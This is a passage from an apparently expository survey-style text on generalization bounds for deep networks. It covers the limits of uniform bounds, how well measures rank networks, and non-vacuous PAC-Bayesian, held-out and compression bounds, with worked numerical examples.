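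The problematic classifiers in the linear example have higher training error than test error, so the example is also consistent with a guarantee that test error is not much higher than training error. The covering bounds are stated in this one-sided form, but they depend on the Rademacher complexity, which is still large in this example.

Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe Nagarajan and Kolter's result too broadly when they say it proves that every uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning, because such classes contain networks that memorise noise. Uniform bounds over a fixed class are informative when there are enough examples for the size of the class. The original result is also stronger than their description in one respect, because it applies even after one removes all networks that training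 would not produce.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer called the results important, while another found the title's claim original but did not think it was correct.

### Correlation with the true gap

NVAC measures how far a bound is from being informative, but not whether it ranks networks correctly. Multiplying a bound on the gap by 1,000 raises its NVAC at least a millionfold but leaves its ranking of networks unchanged. Conversely, the noisy-network bound has almost the same NVAC for a network trained on random labels as for one trained on true labels, if both have the same shape and training ramp loss.

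The spectral measure failed the ranking test by Jiang and colleagues. Parameter-counting bounds would also do badly in one respect, because they increase with depth, while the deeper networks in the test had smaller generalization gaps. A bound with a small NVAC therefore doesn't necessarily help in choosing between architectures.

Correlations are also limited because they depend on which networks are tested. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) cites 2020 work by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues showing that a measure can look reliable under some experimental conditions and unreliable under others. The 2026 study extends the question to test images that differ from the training data, using corrupted and perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 and three convolutional architectures. Measures based on sharpness (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change)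 and on the gradient with respect to the input were among the best, but how useful a measure was depended strongly on the type of test data.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile. They found that changing the learning rate, or switching between variants of stochastic gradient descent, can reverse the trend of a network's path norm as the training set grows while barely affecting its performance. This is a serious problem for norm-based explanations, because a norm that rises with more data under one training method and falls under another cannot alone explain why both networks improve.

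A measure that is stable across training settings can still miss differences in the complexity of the data entirely. Zhang and Louis report this for a PAC-Bayesian measure based on the distance of the weights from the origin, which is less sensitive to training settings than many others. A bound based on the marginal likelihood, roughly the probability that a random network from the prior fits the training labels, does capture these differences. It describes the architecture and the data together, so it is not computed from the trained weights.

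Other recent studies use more demanding tests. *Flatness After All?* (2025) compares measures of curvature with ordinary cross-validation, which estimates test error by holding back part of the training data. A complicated measure is of little practical use if it predicts the gap less well than a few held-out examples. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tests pairs of measures on networks that all have a small training loss. It counts how often a pair predicts the wrong order of two gaps and checks the signs of the coefficients in a regression. The signs matter because a regression can fit the gaps well even when a measure's coefficient has the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts.

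### Non-vacuous bounds of other kinds

Non-vacuous bounds exist for large networks, but most do not cover a whole class of networks in advance. The simplest uses held-out data. If 10,000 test images play no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate within 0.016 of the error rate on those images, with 99 percent probability. This holds for a network of any size or norms.

PAC-Bayesian bounds can use the training data itself. Leroux and colleagues give a version by Olivier Catoni for networks drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ that one may choose after training. For losses between 0 and 1, a prior $\pi$ and a number $\lambda>0$, both fixed in advance, the average gap is at most

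$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8m}.$$

The best $\lambda$ reduces this to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Since $\lambda$ must not depend on the data, one chooses it from a list, which adds a small term to the bound. With 60,000 examples, the bound on the gap is below 1 when the KL divergence is below about 120,000.

For example, suppose training moves the weights a distance of 10 from their initial values, and the network still works well if we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every weight. If the prior is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, centered at the initial weights, the KL divergence is $10^2/(2\times0.1^2)=5{,}000$. The gap is then at most about 0.20, however many weights the network has. The covering bounds cannot use this tolerance to noise, because a cover has to approximate every network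 in the class, including those whose outputs change a lot when the weights change slightly.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy optimised the distribution $Q$ after training and obtained error bounds of roughly 16 to 22 percent for networks on a two-class version of MNIST. These bounds apply to the randomly perturbed networks, not to the original ones.

Compression gives another kind of bound. If a network has a description of $B$ bits in a code fixed before training, its gap is at most

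$$\sqrt{\frac{B\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, a description of 10,000 bits gives a bound of 0.24, and the bound becomes vacuous at about 173,000 bits. For the network of width 1,500, 173,000 bits is only 0.03 bits per weight, so a useful bound needs extreme compression that still keeps the training error low. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues combined compression with a PAC-Bayesian argument and bounded the error rate on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, by about 96.5 percent. This is barely informative, since random guessing has an error rate of 99.9 percent.

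Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani leave these methods out of their comparison because the methods work in two steps, first finding a good network and then certifying it. A held-out test shows that a network works but not why training found it. PAC-Bayesian and compression bounds also identify a property of the trained network, such as tolerance to noise or a short description, that is enough for a small generalization gap, but they do not explain why training leads to networks with that property.

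The bounds surveyed by Leroux and colleagues lie between these approaches. They cover only the weights that training passes through on its way to the final network. For $m$ examples, their typical form is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the visited set}+\text{its dependence on the data}+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

up to constants. The visited set can be far smaller than the whole class, but it depends on the training sample, and the second term accounts for this dependence. Leroux and colleagues call this term intractable for practical training methods. Recent work replaces it with an assumption of stability, that changing a few training examples changes the visited set only slightly.
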